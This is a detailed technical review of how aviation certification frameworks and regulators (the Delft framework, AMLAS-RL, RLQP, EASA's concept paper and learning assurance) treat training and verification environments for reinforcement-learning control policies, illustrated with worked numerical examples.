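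### Can engineers verify a frozen policy like any other software?

One could object that all this concerns how the policy was trained, which should not matter once training has stopped, because a frozen policy is a fixed function. An authority does not need to know whether an engineer found k_θ by calculation or by a lucky guess, provided the finished control law passes its tests. By the same reasoning, it should not need to know how an algorithm found the weights of a network.

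van Wesel and Goodloe give an example that supports this view. Two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, proposed replacing large lookup tables in aircraft fuel gauges with a neural network, and they could verify the finished network because it no longer changed.

But a fuel gauge does not affect how much fuel is in the tank. A controller's output affects its own next input, so its safety depends on how the plant responds. Suppose a frozen policy observes an error x and always issues the command u = −1.5x. If b is how strongly the plant responds to a command, the next error is

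x + b·u = (1 − 1.5b) · x

With b = 1, an initial error of 4 becomes −2, then 1, then −0.5, and keeps shrinking toward zero. With b = 1.5, it becomes −5, then 6.25, then about −7.8, and keeps growing. The policy is the same in both cases and would pass the same software tests, but only the first system is safe.

Open-loop verification checks the network alone. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) defines closed-loop verification as treating the network as a controller inside a dynamical system and checking whether the system's path satisfies a safety property. The engine speed limit in the gearbox example needs closed-loop verification. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that any requirement about a sequence of actions does too, because without a model of the environment any action could lead to any state.

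*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, concludes that open-loop tools cannot show that a control system stays safe over time. Closed-loop tools calculate, step by step, which states the network and plant could reach together. They have to approximate, and the errors accumulate, so their guarantees cover only a limited number of steps. Nonlinear plants make the problem harder. *Closing the Loop* (2026) investigates whether one scalable method can handle both open-loop and closed-loop verification.

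VerSAILLE, a method that *Vancomycert* also describes, comes closest to what the objector wants. Engineers first prove that a controller will keep the plant safe if its actions stay within a certain envelope, then use this proof to derive a condition on the network. Any network that meets the condition inherits the guarantee, with no time limit. VerSAILLE's developers have demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance. The check on the network is open-loop and does not depend on how the network was trained. However, the proof that the envelope is safe still relies on equations for the aircraft's motion.

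The objection is right that the verification model can differ from the training model. If an applicant has a strong, independent verification environment that covers the whole operational design domain, the training environment can be crude. A policy from a poor simulator will probably fail verification, which costs the applicant money but does not endanger passengers. An authority with a complete proof over the domain would need to know very little about training.

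For most policies, the evidence will consist of tests at selected points, which makes the training environment more important. Engineers can use the pitch-hold law's formula to predict its behaviour between test points, but a network may behave unexpectedly there. A record of the conditions the policy was trained on helps them decide where to test. The gearbox policy that was rarely trained on the steepest slopes, for example, needs many tests on them.

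### Why one simulator should not do both jobs

Suppose the applicant verifies the landing policy in the simulator used to train it. In 10,000 simulated approaches, the hard-landing rate is 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and the average reward is about 0.58. A million more approaches would bring the estimate closer to 2%. The true rate is 3%, but no number of trials in this simulator can reveal it, because the simulator error that made the policy continue also makes continuing look safe.

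In Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle example, three closely matching arrival rates all depend on the same simulator. The verification team obtained 60.8%, and the developers obtained 60.2% from their own 1,000 trials. The verification team also calculated 60.4% from a simplified mathematical model of the missions, using probabilities estimated from 5,000 further trials in the simulator. Although the verification team was independent, it had no other source for the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings. Imrie and colleagues assume for the example that the simulator captures these perfectly. If it exaggerated the grip of the wheels, all three figures could be wrong together.

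Training also tends to make a simulator's errors more serious than they first appear. The optimiser selects behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that does so only because the simulator is wrong. The simulated score is therefore too optimistic on average, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this simulation optimisation bias.

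In the landing example, suppose the true p is 0.024, so the true value of continuing is 0.496. Engineers estimate p as either 0.014 or 0.034, with equal probability, so their estimates are right on average.

| Estimate of p | Action learned | Score in simulator | Real score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.014 | Continue | 0.706 | 0.496 |
| 0.034 | Go around | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.603 | 0.498 |

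The simulator overstates the policy's performance by about 0.1 on average. When its estimate of p is too low, the policy continues and the error raises the policy's score. When the estimate is too high, the policy goes around, so the error does not lower the score. A verification environment with its own estimate of p would not have this bias, because the policy was not selected for its performance there.

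That advantage disappears if developers keep retraining until the policy passes. They learn something about the verification environment from each failure, and after enough rounds it becomes a second training environment. Even if they cannot see the verification plan, they get some information about it because failed policies go back to them. An applicant could reserve part of the verification environment for the final candidate.

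Two simulators are not necessarily independent either. If both use wind data from the same weather records, p may be 0.02 in both. For the landing decision, it matters most that the two values of p come from different data. This has a drawback, because the developers would like to train on the best data available, and anything they train on is no longer independent. Separate data matter most in tasks that need very precise actions, for which *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) predicts that direct transfer from an imprecise simulator will fail.

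### Early work at NASA and York

In a 2017 NASA memorandum, Van Wesel and Goodloe sort the assumptions behind a learned system into four layers: the operating environment, the platform (such as sensors and engines), the data and the algorithm. Each layer can depend on the ones before it. For example, a sensor may be 95% accurate only within a certain temperature range. If the weather is colder than that, the assumption about the sensor fails, and assumptions about the data it recorded may fail too. In a conventional program, a noisy reading affects the output at that moment, but noise in training data can affect everything a learned policy does afterwards.

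For their gearbox, they assumed that sensor readings would be within 5% of the true value and that sensors would never fail. They thought assumptions about the environment would often be easy to check in service. For instance, an accelerometer can detect a slope of more than 20%. But they said the common assumption that training and operating data follow the same distribution is always false to some degree. They discussed reward only briefly, listing the designer's belief that it will produce good behaviour as another assumption.

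In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) sketched a safety case whose top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, depends on a definition of the environment, because the environment determines the rewards and costs. They warned that overprotective rewards could remove the benefits of learning, while lenient ones could greatly increase the risk. In the landing example, if a hard landing had a cost of 200, the policy would go around whenever its probability p exceeded 0.25%. With a cost of 2, the policy would continue the approach until p exceeded one in six.

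They also suggested letting the system learn in a simulation where it could not hurt anyone, but noted that the gap between simulation and reality would complicate this. They only outlined their safety case and left the supporting evidence for later work. The safety case assumed a system that keeps learning in service, so much of it concerns how the system can change its behaviour safely, which is not a problem for a frozen policy.

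Imrie and colleagues published a more practical method in 2025. It treats the simulator as a source of data and applies four criteria that its predecessor used for datasets. The simulator should reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance). The training plan should encourage the learner to explore and to revisit states where appropriate (balance). Developers design the reward after setting the data requirements, but the reward influences which states the learner visits and therefore whether its data are balanced. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

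Regulators were moving in a similar direction. Aviation Today (2021) quotes an EASA paper that proposed shifting assurance towards the data, the learning and its verification. EASA's early guidance concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. EASA later extended it to reinforcement learning in a draft called Proposed Issue 03, which it still described as "Proposed" in September 2026.

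## What do proposed frameworks require applicants to show about the environment?

Researchers published proposed frameworks while EASA was still drafting its guidance. Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft wrote theirs for air transport, and Imrie and colleagues at the University of York wrote theirs for any machine in which software controls a physical process. Michigan Technological University and its partners developed a third, the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP), with US Army funding. Applicants don't have to follow any of the three.

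### How the Delft framework sets its levels

Ribeiro and colleagues grade each application by its criticality, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do, and its autonomy, which is how far the policy decides without a person. Path planning and air traffic control score high on criticality, while crew allocation scores low. A taxiing system can fall at either end of the autonomy scale, because it may only predict how long taxiing will take or it may steer the aircraft.

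Together, the two scales put an application at one of four levels, from D (minor consequences) to A (catastrophic). The applicant must consider the worst foreseeable outcome and, if in doubt, assume the higher level. Some of the grades are debatable. For example, attitude control, which keeps the aircraft's nose and wings at the right angles, gets the lower autonomy grade, although no pilot could approve each movement of the elevator.

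The level determines what the applicant has to show. The table lists the requirements for the environment, for the simulated aircraft (or other equipment that carries out the actions), and for later changes to the policy.

| Level | Training environment | Simulated aircraft | Changes to the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Applicant declares that it fairly represents operation | Applicant declares that it fairly represents the real one | Applicant declares that existing functions will not suffer |
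| C | Proof of "a good degree of similarity" to operation | Use cases show that it fairly represents the real one | Extensive robustness tests over the expected range of operations |
| B | Proof that it is similar to operation. Applicant identifies, categorises, represents, tests and validates the main uncertainties and disturbances | Highly faithful model. Safeguards detect when the real aircraft performs differently | Retraining requires a new certification. Applicant can certify extra training for new situations separately, if existing behaviour demonstrably stays the same |
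| A | Real operation under safe conditions, or a high-fidelity simulator. Applicant does the same for all possible ranges of uncertainty and disturbance | Training uses real data from the aircraft. Safeguards limit the policy's control when performance is not as expected | Any change requires a new certification |

Training in real operation would remove most doubts about fidelity, but severe gusts are too rare for a policy to get much practice in them, and nobody would let it learn from real hard landings. Most Level A applicants would therefore need the simulator.

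### Comparing the training environment with operation

Ribeiro and colleagues want the applicant to describe the variables and disturbances in operation, the range of states, and the changes the policy's actions cause. The landing policy from the previous section, which either continues an approach or goes around, illustrates what this would involve.

The applicant would list every variable and disturbance that can affect a real approach, such as gusts, visibility and runway grip, and show how the simulator represents each one. A reviewer would then notice if every simulated runway were dry.

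The applicant would compare the states that are feasible in operation (speeds, heights and winds) with those in which the policy was tested. When nobody can say which states are feasible, the applicant has to define the range in which the policy responds safely, which amounts to an operational design domain.

The third comparison covers transitions: how the environment responds to each action, and how certain the applicant is about this. One example is p, the probability of a hard landing. If engineers counted 20 hard landings in 1,000 recorded approaches, their estimate of p is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The policy should go around if p exceeds 2.4%, which falls within that interval, so the data do not settle which action is right, and an applicant who reported only the 2% would hide this uncertainty.

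The comparisons leave out how often each state occurs in training, because a range shows only the extremes. They also leave out the reward. Both affect what a policy learns. For example, raising the penalty for a hard landing from 20 to 25 made the policy go around instead of landing, but none of the environment requirements mentions the reward. A reviewer might still find it in the code for the training conditions, which the applicant has to submit.

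### The simulated aircraft and its actions

A policy learns what a particular aircraft can do, so Ribeiro and colleagues require the simulated aircraft's performance limits to match those of the real one. Suppose a policy for avoiding other traffic trained on a simulated aircraft that turns at 3 degrees per second, but the real one turns at only 2. A 30-degree turn then takes 15 seconds instead of 10, and at 250 metres per second the aircraft flies another 1.25 kilometres before it completes the turn. The applicant must also examine communication delays and define the expected interactions with other aircraft.

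Further requirements cover actions that accept a bad state for a while because a better one follows, such as passing too close to one aircraft to stay clear of two others. At the lower levels, the applicant has to declare such states and assess their risk. At Levels B and A, the applicant has to analyze the most common states and show that the policy does not enter them. If these states are blocked during training, the learner explores less and may end up with a worse policy.

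The strictest limit applies to neural networks. At Levels B and A, if a policy is small enough to write out as a table with one action for each state, the applicant must analyse the whole table. Nobody can do this for a large network, so at those levels the applicant may use one only for combinations of state and action that have already been tested.

Taken literally, this would rule out almost any learned flight controller. Speed and pitch angle vary continuously, so an aircraft is almost never in exactly the same state as in a test. Testing a fine grid of states is not practical either. If a policy observes eight quantities and engineers divide each into 100 steps, there are 10¹⁶ combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 320 years and leave the states between grid points untested.

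The rule makes more sense if a state counts as tested when it is close enough to a state that was actually tested. Suppose engineers can prove that a network changes its elevator command by at most 2 degrees for each degree of pitch error, and they test it at every half degree of pitch error. Every pitch error is then within a quarter of a degree of a tested one, so the command is always within half a degree of the command at the nearest tested point. This example has only one input. With eight, engineers would again have to test the full grid. The argument also fails for the landing policy, because its action switches abruptly.

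The Level B requirements also contradict each other. The environment requirements include a "full analysis of all state/actions", but according to the algorithm requirements, full explainability is impossible for approximate methods such as neural networks. Under a strict reading, no neural network could reach Level B, or Level A either, since the levels are cumulative. Ribeiro and colleagues probably did not intend this, because they provide a separate rule for networks at both levels.

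### When the policy or the world changes

The retraining rules are strict because new training can alter any of a network's actions. At Level B, an applicant may certify extra training separately if it leaves existing behaviour unchanged. This option will be hard to use because the applicant would have to show that the new network acts like the old one in every situation the old certificate covers, which raises the problem of continuous states again.

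At Level A, even a small correction requires a new certification. This is cautious, but it could keep a known fault in service longer if the operator cannot afford to certify the repair.

The renewal rules cover changes to the policy but not to the environment. Suppose an airline finds after a year that hard landings follow 3% of continued approaches instead of 2%. The comparison of transitions is now wrong, but the rules don't require the airline to revisit it because the certified policy hasn't changed. Although Level A requires safeguards against states outside the tested range, these approaches may all be within that range.

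### How similar is similar enough?

A simulator in which 98% of continued approaches end well looks very similar to a world in which 97% do, yet the policy trained in the simulator takes the wrong action. Ribeiro and colleagues give no measure of similarity or threshold for it, so an applicant and an authority could disagree about whether this simulator has "a good degree of similarity" without either being wrong.

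"High fidelity" at Level A has the same weakness. A simulator could reproduce clouds and runway lights in great detail and still have the wrong gusts. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), a proposal for certifying simulators that are themselves learned from data, explains that conventional accreditation requires sufficient fidelity for a declared use rather than maximum realism. For the landing policy, a simulator would be sufficient if its error in p were too small to change the preferred action.

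The same paper proposes judging the simulator's fidelity for the actions that the policy under test selects. A retrained policy may choose actions that the old one never did, and evidence that the simulator was accurate for the old policy may not cover them.

The requirement to cover "all possible" ranges of disturbance is also impossible to verify, because a reviewer can identify omissions from a list but can never show that it is complete. Conventional certification avoids this problem by setting limits, as the gust rule for large aircraft does. An authority could publish similar limits for training environments, which would make Level A demanding but possible to meet.

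Ribeiro and colleagues call their work an initial framework, not a complete solution. They planned to try it on applications near the end of development, and to add benchmarks for training environments and guidance on building them. They also point out that people may fully understand how training differs from operation only after a policy has entered service, but from Level C upwards the applicant has to prove that the two are similar before then.

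### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie and colleagues' method, AMLAS-RL, is based on Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a York method for building safety arguments about machine learning. The AMLAS guidance was written with supervised learning in mind. A notice from the UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants may consider for certified air systems.

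The environment enters the AMLAS-RL argument at several points:

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system and its operating environment, then gives the learned component its safety requirements. The delivery vehicle's limit on collisions comes from this stage, because staff who recover a damaged vehicle are at risk.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these requirements for the engineers. The policy fully controls the vehicle, so they carry over unchanged. The team flags collisions and time in unsafe zones as violations that conflict with the aim of reaching the goal.
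3. **Data management.** AMLAS produces datasets here. AMLAS-RL produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. The choice of simulator, the starting positions and the end of an episode belong to the training plan.
4. **Model learning.** Developers design the reward, record it in a log, train one or more policies and select the best using their internal tests.
5. **Verification.** A separate team carries out the verification plan, which the developers have not seen.
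6. **Deployment.** The team returns to the description of the operating environment from the first stage and tests the complete system in realistic scenarios. It logs sequences of states that lead to errors, since a single bad action may not explain a failure.

In the third stage, the simulator replaces the operating environment. The plan should justify this using the four criteria (accuracy, completeness, relevance and balance), but Imrie and colleagues set no thresholds for them. If an error in the simulator's physics goes unnoticed at this point, it can affect both the training and the tests in the next two stages, and the deployment stage is the first real chance to find it. The delivery vehicle failed verification, so it did not reach deployment.

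### What the delivery vehicle's results show

The vehicle had to arrive in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. Imrie and colleagues report the results below, except for the energy row, which is the remainder if every mission ends in arrival, collision or lack of energy.

| | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verification team's 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model of missions |
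| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrived | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

(A rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.)

About a third of all missions ran out of energy, far more than ended in a collision. In the developers' trials, successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so they took only about 89 steps. Most of the vehicles that ran out were therefore probably not just a little slow.

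The training environment offers a possible explanation. The policy's 48 inputs are all range readings, so it does not know how much energy it has left. The reward does not mention energy either. At each step, the vehicle earns β times the distance by which it has come closer to the goal, where β is a constant. Over a mission of T steps, with D for the distance to the goal, these rewards add up to

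β(D₀ − D₁) + β(D₁ − D₂) + … + β(D_{T−1} − D_T) = β(D₀ − D_T)

The intermediate terms in the reward cancel when summed, so, penalties aside, a vehicle that arrives after 400 steps earns the same total as one that arrives after 89, although the slower one would have run out of energy in service. Learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, which favours speed a little, but nothing in the 500-step training episodes marks step 250 as a deadline. The arrival rate alone would not have revealed this problem, but a reviewer could have found it by comparing the safety requirements with the observed variables and the reward.

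The verification model needs review as well. The team reduced each mission to a few quantities, such as the remaining energy and the distance to the obstacle, and used a program to calculate the probability of each outcome. As printed, the paper's formulas require a collision (outcome 2) in at least 60% of missions and arrival (outcome 3) in at most 10%. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only if the two outcomes are swapped.

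Imrie and colleagues point to an earlier safety case that another group built for a reinforcement learning component on a small self-driving car made by Quanser. That group used only three AMLAS stages and applied them after the component was finished. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes that group's work in a survey of assurance methods for driving. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues propose a framework called SAFE-RL because they find safety cases for reinforcement learning components hard to construct.

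Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), two of whom are members of the York team, have since written in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for autonomous AI systems still has gaps to close before it reaches the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They expect their suggested extensions to "go some way" towards reducing these gaps.

### The Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process

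*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven steps. The team writes requirements, then implements the algorithm and the simulation environment. It defines the reward and the safety requirements, trains the policy, evaluates it, compares it with policies from other algorithms, and integrates the chosen policy into the system. Experience in use can lead to new requirements.

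The simulation environment comes in the second step and the safety requirements in the third. AMLAS-RL puts the requirements before the environment, which seems better. If a drone's main hazard turns out to be gusts between trees, the simulator needs a good model of wind near trees, and a team that has already built its simulator may have to revise it.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) describe RLQP's hazard analysis in more detail in *RL-STPA*. They divide a mission into phases and look for unsafe actions in each, such as turning too late or not sharply enough. They then disturb the simulation with sensor noise, delays, slow actuators, fog or wind to see when such actions occur.

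Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 metres per second. In tests with a single tree, it succeeded in every flight in calm air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate was 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. From these results, they conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, if the obstacles do not vary in size.

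Deriving an operating limit from tests is a sensible idea, but this limit has weak support. The rates appear to come from 20 flights per condition, so 95% means 19 successes. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree in calm air, which breaks one of the study's own safety constraints, although it did not crash. (The 2025 slides say that it kept its distance in calm air, with the same 100% success rate.)

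The 40% success rate in the strongest wind, 18 metres per second, raises a question about the simulator. If the drone's limit of 15 metres per second is its speed through the air, it cannot make headway against that wind, so the success rate depends on the wind's direction or on how the simulator applies the wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the simulation is faithful and that real flights may reveal other failures.

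The slides report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The later paper describes the extra training, 3 million steps at each wind level, but leaves its results for future work. If each rate comes from 20 flights, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But wind is now part of the training environment, so the team would need another test to show how the policy copes with a disturbance it has not practised. Under the Delft rules, the retrained policy would need full recertification at Level A. At Level B, the applicant could certify just the new behaviour in wind, but would have to show that the behaviour in calm air had not changed.

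### Who checks the simulator?

The three frameworks can be compared by who judges fidelity, what evidence they accept, and whether verification has an environment of its own.

| | Delft framework | AMLAS-RL | RLQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges fidelity | The applicant at Level D. From Level C, the applicant has to prove it, presumably to the authority | The team justifies its data requirements in a report, and reviewers of the safety case can challenge it | No named judge. The hazard analysis assumes fidelity |
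| Evidence | Comparison with operation, use cases, analysis of actions, robustness tests | A safety argument supported by tests from two teams, model checking and integration tests | Hazard analysis and success rates with and without disturbances |
| Separate verification environment | Not required | Separate team and plan, but the same simulator in the example | Not a stated requirement. The drone tests vary the simulated conditions |

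AMLAS-RL provides the most independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. A verification team that writes its own plan can discover that the vehicle struggles near obstacles, which the developers' random trials missed. RLQP's disturbances are better for finding where a policy stops working. But neither will necessarily reveal an error in the simulator. Finding one requires comparing the simulator with measurements from operation.

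The Delft framework requires such a comparison in principle, but does not specify whether the measurements may be the same ones engineers used to build the simulator. A simulator tends to match the data it was built from, so an authority should ask for other data as well.

### A safety argument about the environment itself

Some engineers have started to treat the training environment as a product that needs its own assurance. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper et al., 2026) describes a digital twin of UK airspace used to train and test AI systems that direct aircraft. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system that its developers can update with data from the original. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, developed this one.

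Their main claim is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely it matches recorded data. Fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing, whether the detail is fine enough and whether aircraft behave plausibly.

Engineers build the argument in steps. They check the processed data against the real world, then the digital twin's replay of past flights against those data, and then its predictions of flight paths against the replay. They consider the AI systems that use the twin only after these checks. If a predicted path is wrong, they can trace the error to the data, to a simplification in the virtual airspace or to the prediction model. Each step relies on the one before, so an error they miss in the data can affect every later step.

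This produces specific statements about how the twin differs from operation, which are much more useful to an authority than a declaration of fair representation. For example, the twin works with aircraft positions at six-second intervals, and an aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. It does not yet support holding patterns. It also treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. A policy trained in the twin would therefore never encounter a pilot who responds to such an instruction by flying faster than the minimum, and might leave too little space behind a slower aircraft.

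The twin has the same weakness as the delivery vehicle's simulator, because policies are both trained and tested in it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), a companion paper, describes a partial remedy. Qualified air traffic controllers can watch a simulation, question or interrupt the AI system, and replay the simulation afterward. They may notice traffic that behaves unrealistically, but they would probably miss a small error in the wind.

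Keane and colleagues have so far used their assurance case to set out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. They do not yet claim that the twin is good enough for its intended use.

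## What do regulators and standards ask for now?

As of autumn 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a binding aviation rule specifically for reinforcement learning, but the general rules still apply. Section 25.1309, for example, requires the systems of a large aircraft to perform as intended in its operating and environmental conditions, whether an engineer designed the control law or an algorithm learned it. An applicant with a learned pitch-hold policy would have to meet that requirement, but would have no accepted means of compliance for the learned part.

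When a design is too novel for the existing rules, authorities can write special conditions for that project, which bind the applicant. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA has worked on several AI certification projects, including updates to special conditions for large aeroplanes. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection. Both functions inform the crew without moving a control surface, so certifying them would settle little about how to certify learned controllers.

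The more specific documents are all unfinished or exploratory. EASA has a concept paper and a draft rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a roadmap.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
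| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Exploratory, but EASA can apply it in a project | Not covered |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Exploratory draft | Covered |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft rule | Planned for a later extension |
| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft standard | Not covered |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Plan, not a rule | No specific requirements |

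### EASA's concept paper

EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable, but not as definitive guidance, and does not guarantee that an applicant who follows them will get approval. EASA may still refer to Issue 02 in a certification review item, a document it uses to settle an issue within one project, and the applicant then has to respond.

Issue 02 covers Level 1 automation, in which the AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which it works with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. A learned pitch hold that the pilot supervises would probably be Level 2. A drone that flies with nobody watching would be Level 3, which Issue 02 leaves for later.

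Issue 02 also leaves out reinforcement learning. EASA's AI roadmap counts it as a kind of machine learning, but Issue 02 covers only an initial set of techniques. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that EASA's 2023 text covered only supervised learning. Issue 02 is still the best guide to what EASA will probably want, because the later documents build on it.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

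*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent of the development assurance used for conventional software. The aim is still to find and correct errors, but the errors may now be in the data or the training, where a code review would not find them.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and integration and testing coming up the other. EASA's version has two Vs side by side, which make a W. Suppose a network has to estimate the strength of gusts from an aircraft's own sensors. The work would go roughly like this:

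1. Engineers write requirements, such as an error of at most 2 metres per second, and define the conditions in which the network has to meet them.
2. They collect recordings, label each with the measured gust speed, and check that the recordings cover those conditions. They set some aside for testing.
3. They choose a type of network and a training method, train the network, and measure its errors on the test recordings.
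4. They convert the trained model into a version that runs on the flight computer.
5. They test the converted version on that computer and integrate it into the system.
6. They check the data and learning work independently, then verify the requirements from the first step.

The first V ends with step 3, when the model has been trained. The second V is necessary because converting the model for the flight computer can change its behaviour. Flight computers often have less memory than the machines used for training, so engineers may store each number with fewer digits. For example, an eight-bit elevator command between −20 and +20 degrees can only change in steps of about 0.16 degrees. That is harmless by itself, but the network also rounds thousands of intermediate numbers, and these errors can add up.

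EASA also wants evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it performs adequately on inputs it did not see in training. Statistics gives a simple bound for this. If the network gets a fraction ê of n independent test cases wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate e satisfies

e ≤ ê + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases the square root is about 0.012, so a measured error rate of 1% could really be 2.2%. Reducing that allowance to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million cases. (Tighter bounds exist for small error rates.)

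The bound assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the model will meet in service. Such a sample is hard to get for a gust estimator and harder for a controller, because a controller's actions affect which states it meets next. Engineers can instead apply the formula to whole episodes with the policy in control, but those episodes normally come from a simulator. The formula then bounds the error rate in the simulator and does not account for differences between the simulator and the real aircraft.

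### How a declared domain partly replaces traceability

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft industry standard, lists loss of traceability among the gaps in current certification, because nobody can trace a machine-developed design directly to the aircraft's needs.

EASA's framework partly fills the gap with declared operating conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA defines an operational domain (OD) for the complete AI-based system and an operational design domain (ODD), which must be more detailed, for the AI constituent, the part of the system that contains the trained model. Road-vehicle engineers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system, which aviation calls the OD, so the term "constituent ODD" avoids confusion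 between the two industries.

One of EASA's objectives tells the applicant to define the parameters of the constituent ODD and trace them to those of the OD where applicable. For the landing policy, part of the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Operational domain | Constituent ODD | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wet and dry runways | Friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8 | Number of training episodes and hard-landing rate in each band of friction |
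| Gusts up to 25 knots | Gust speed, the distance over which a gust builds up, and how often each combination occurs | The same figures for each band of gusts |
| Airspeed sensor in working order | Readings up to 0.2 seconds late | Hard-landing rate with the longest delay |

The links connect the conditions to the evidence without going through the network's weights. They work well for exposing omissions, such as training only on dry runways.

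They are much worse than conventional traceability at exposing behaviour that no requirement calls for. A policy might behave strangely in a 12-knot gust on a damp runway, well inside the declared domain, and every row of the table would still be complete. Tests might find the problem if enough of them cover those conditions.

Werner and colleagues say that the constituent ODD has to contain the distributions of the operating parameters as well as their ranges. That makes it much closer to an environment definition than a list of limits would be. With the distributions, a reviewer can see how rarely the steepest slope in the gearbox example occurred.

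Two things are still missing for reinforcement learning. The first is how the plant responds to the model's actions. The constituent ODD describes the conditions a model works in, but Werner and colleagues' account of it does not include this response. A gust estimator does not need it because its estimate does not change the next gust. The second is the reward. In supervised learning, a model learns what a good answer is from labels, which engineers check as part of data management. A policy learns what is good from the reward, so engineers ought to check the reward at least as thoroughly as they would check labels.

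### Deriving a design domain from a concept of operations

EASA's objectives state what the applicant has to produce but leave the method open. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a five-step method. Their academic proposal has no official status.

1. **Concept of operations.** The team describes the current system, why it needs to change, the proposed AI-based system, how people and the system share the tasks, and a set of operational scenarios. Some scenarios have to take the system outside its designed conditions, to show what happens then.
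2. **Operational domain.** The team writes the system's operating conditions in a table with a fixed format.
3. **Functional decomposition.** The team splits the system into functions and identifies those that a learned model will perform.
4. **Constituent ODD.** For each of these, the team derives the parameters, ranges and distributions that the model has to handle.
5. **Architecture.** The team uses the constituent ODD to help choose the model's inputs.

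Before any training, the last step might have caught the likely flaw in the York delivery vehicle, whose policy could not observe how much energy the vehicle had left.

Werner and colleagues apply the method to PYCASX, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. PYCASX belongs to a line of work on ACAS X, which looks up its advice to pilots in a large precalculated table. The table is hard to store on certified avionics hardware, so engineers want to replace much of it with neural networks that need less memory. Because networks alone do not reproduce the table exactly, researchers have proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that saves memory and keeps the advice correct.

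A simplified calculation shows why the OD and the constituent ODD differ. Suppose the OD says that both aircraft fly at up to 250 metres per second. The network's inputs are instead the distance to the other aircraft and their closing speed, which can reach 500 metres per second if they meet head-on. If pilots need 40 seconds' warning, the constituent ODD has to extend to a distance of 20 kilometres. If the sensors reach only 15 kilometres, the warning at the top closing speed falls to 30 seconds, and the team has to change the OD, the sensors or the requirement. The team would also need the distribution of encounters, since fast head-on encounters are much rarer than slow ones and typical traffic would provide few training examples of them.

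For PYCASX, the method produced a more detailed constituent ODD than other teams had defined for the same use. More detail does not guarantee the right parameters, and the comparison does not measure whether the resulting system is safer. Werner and colleagues say that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives, so it cannot support a complete assurance case.

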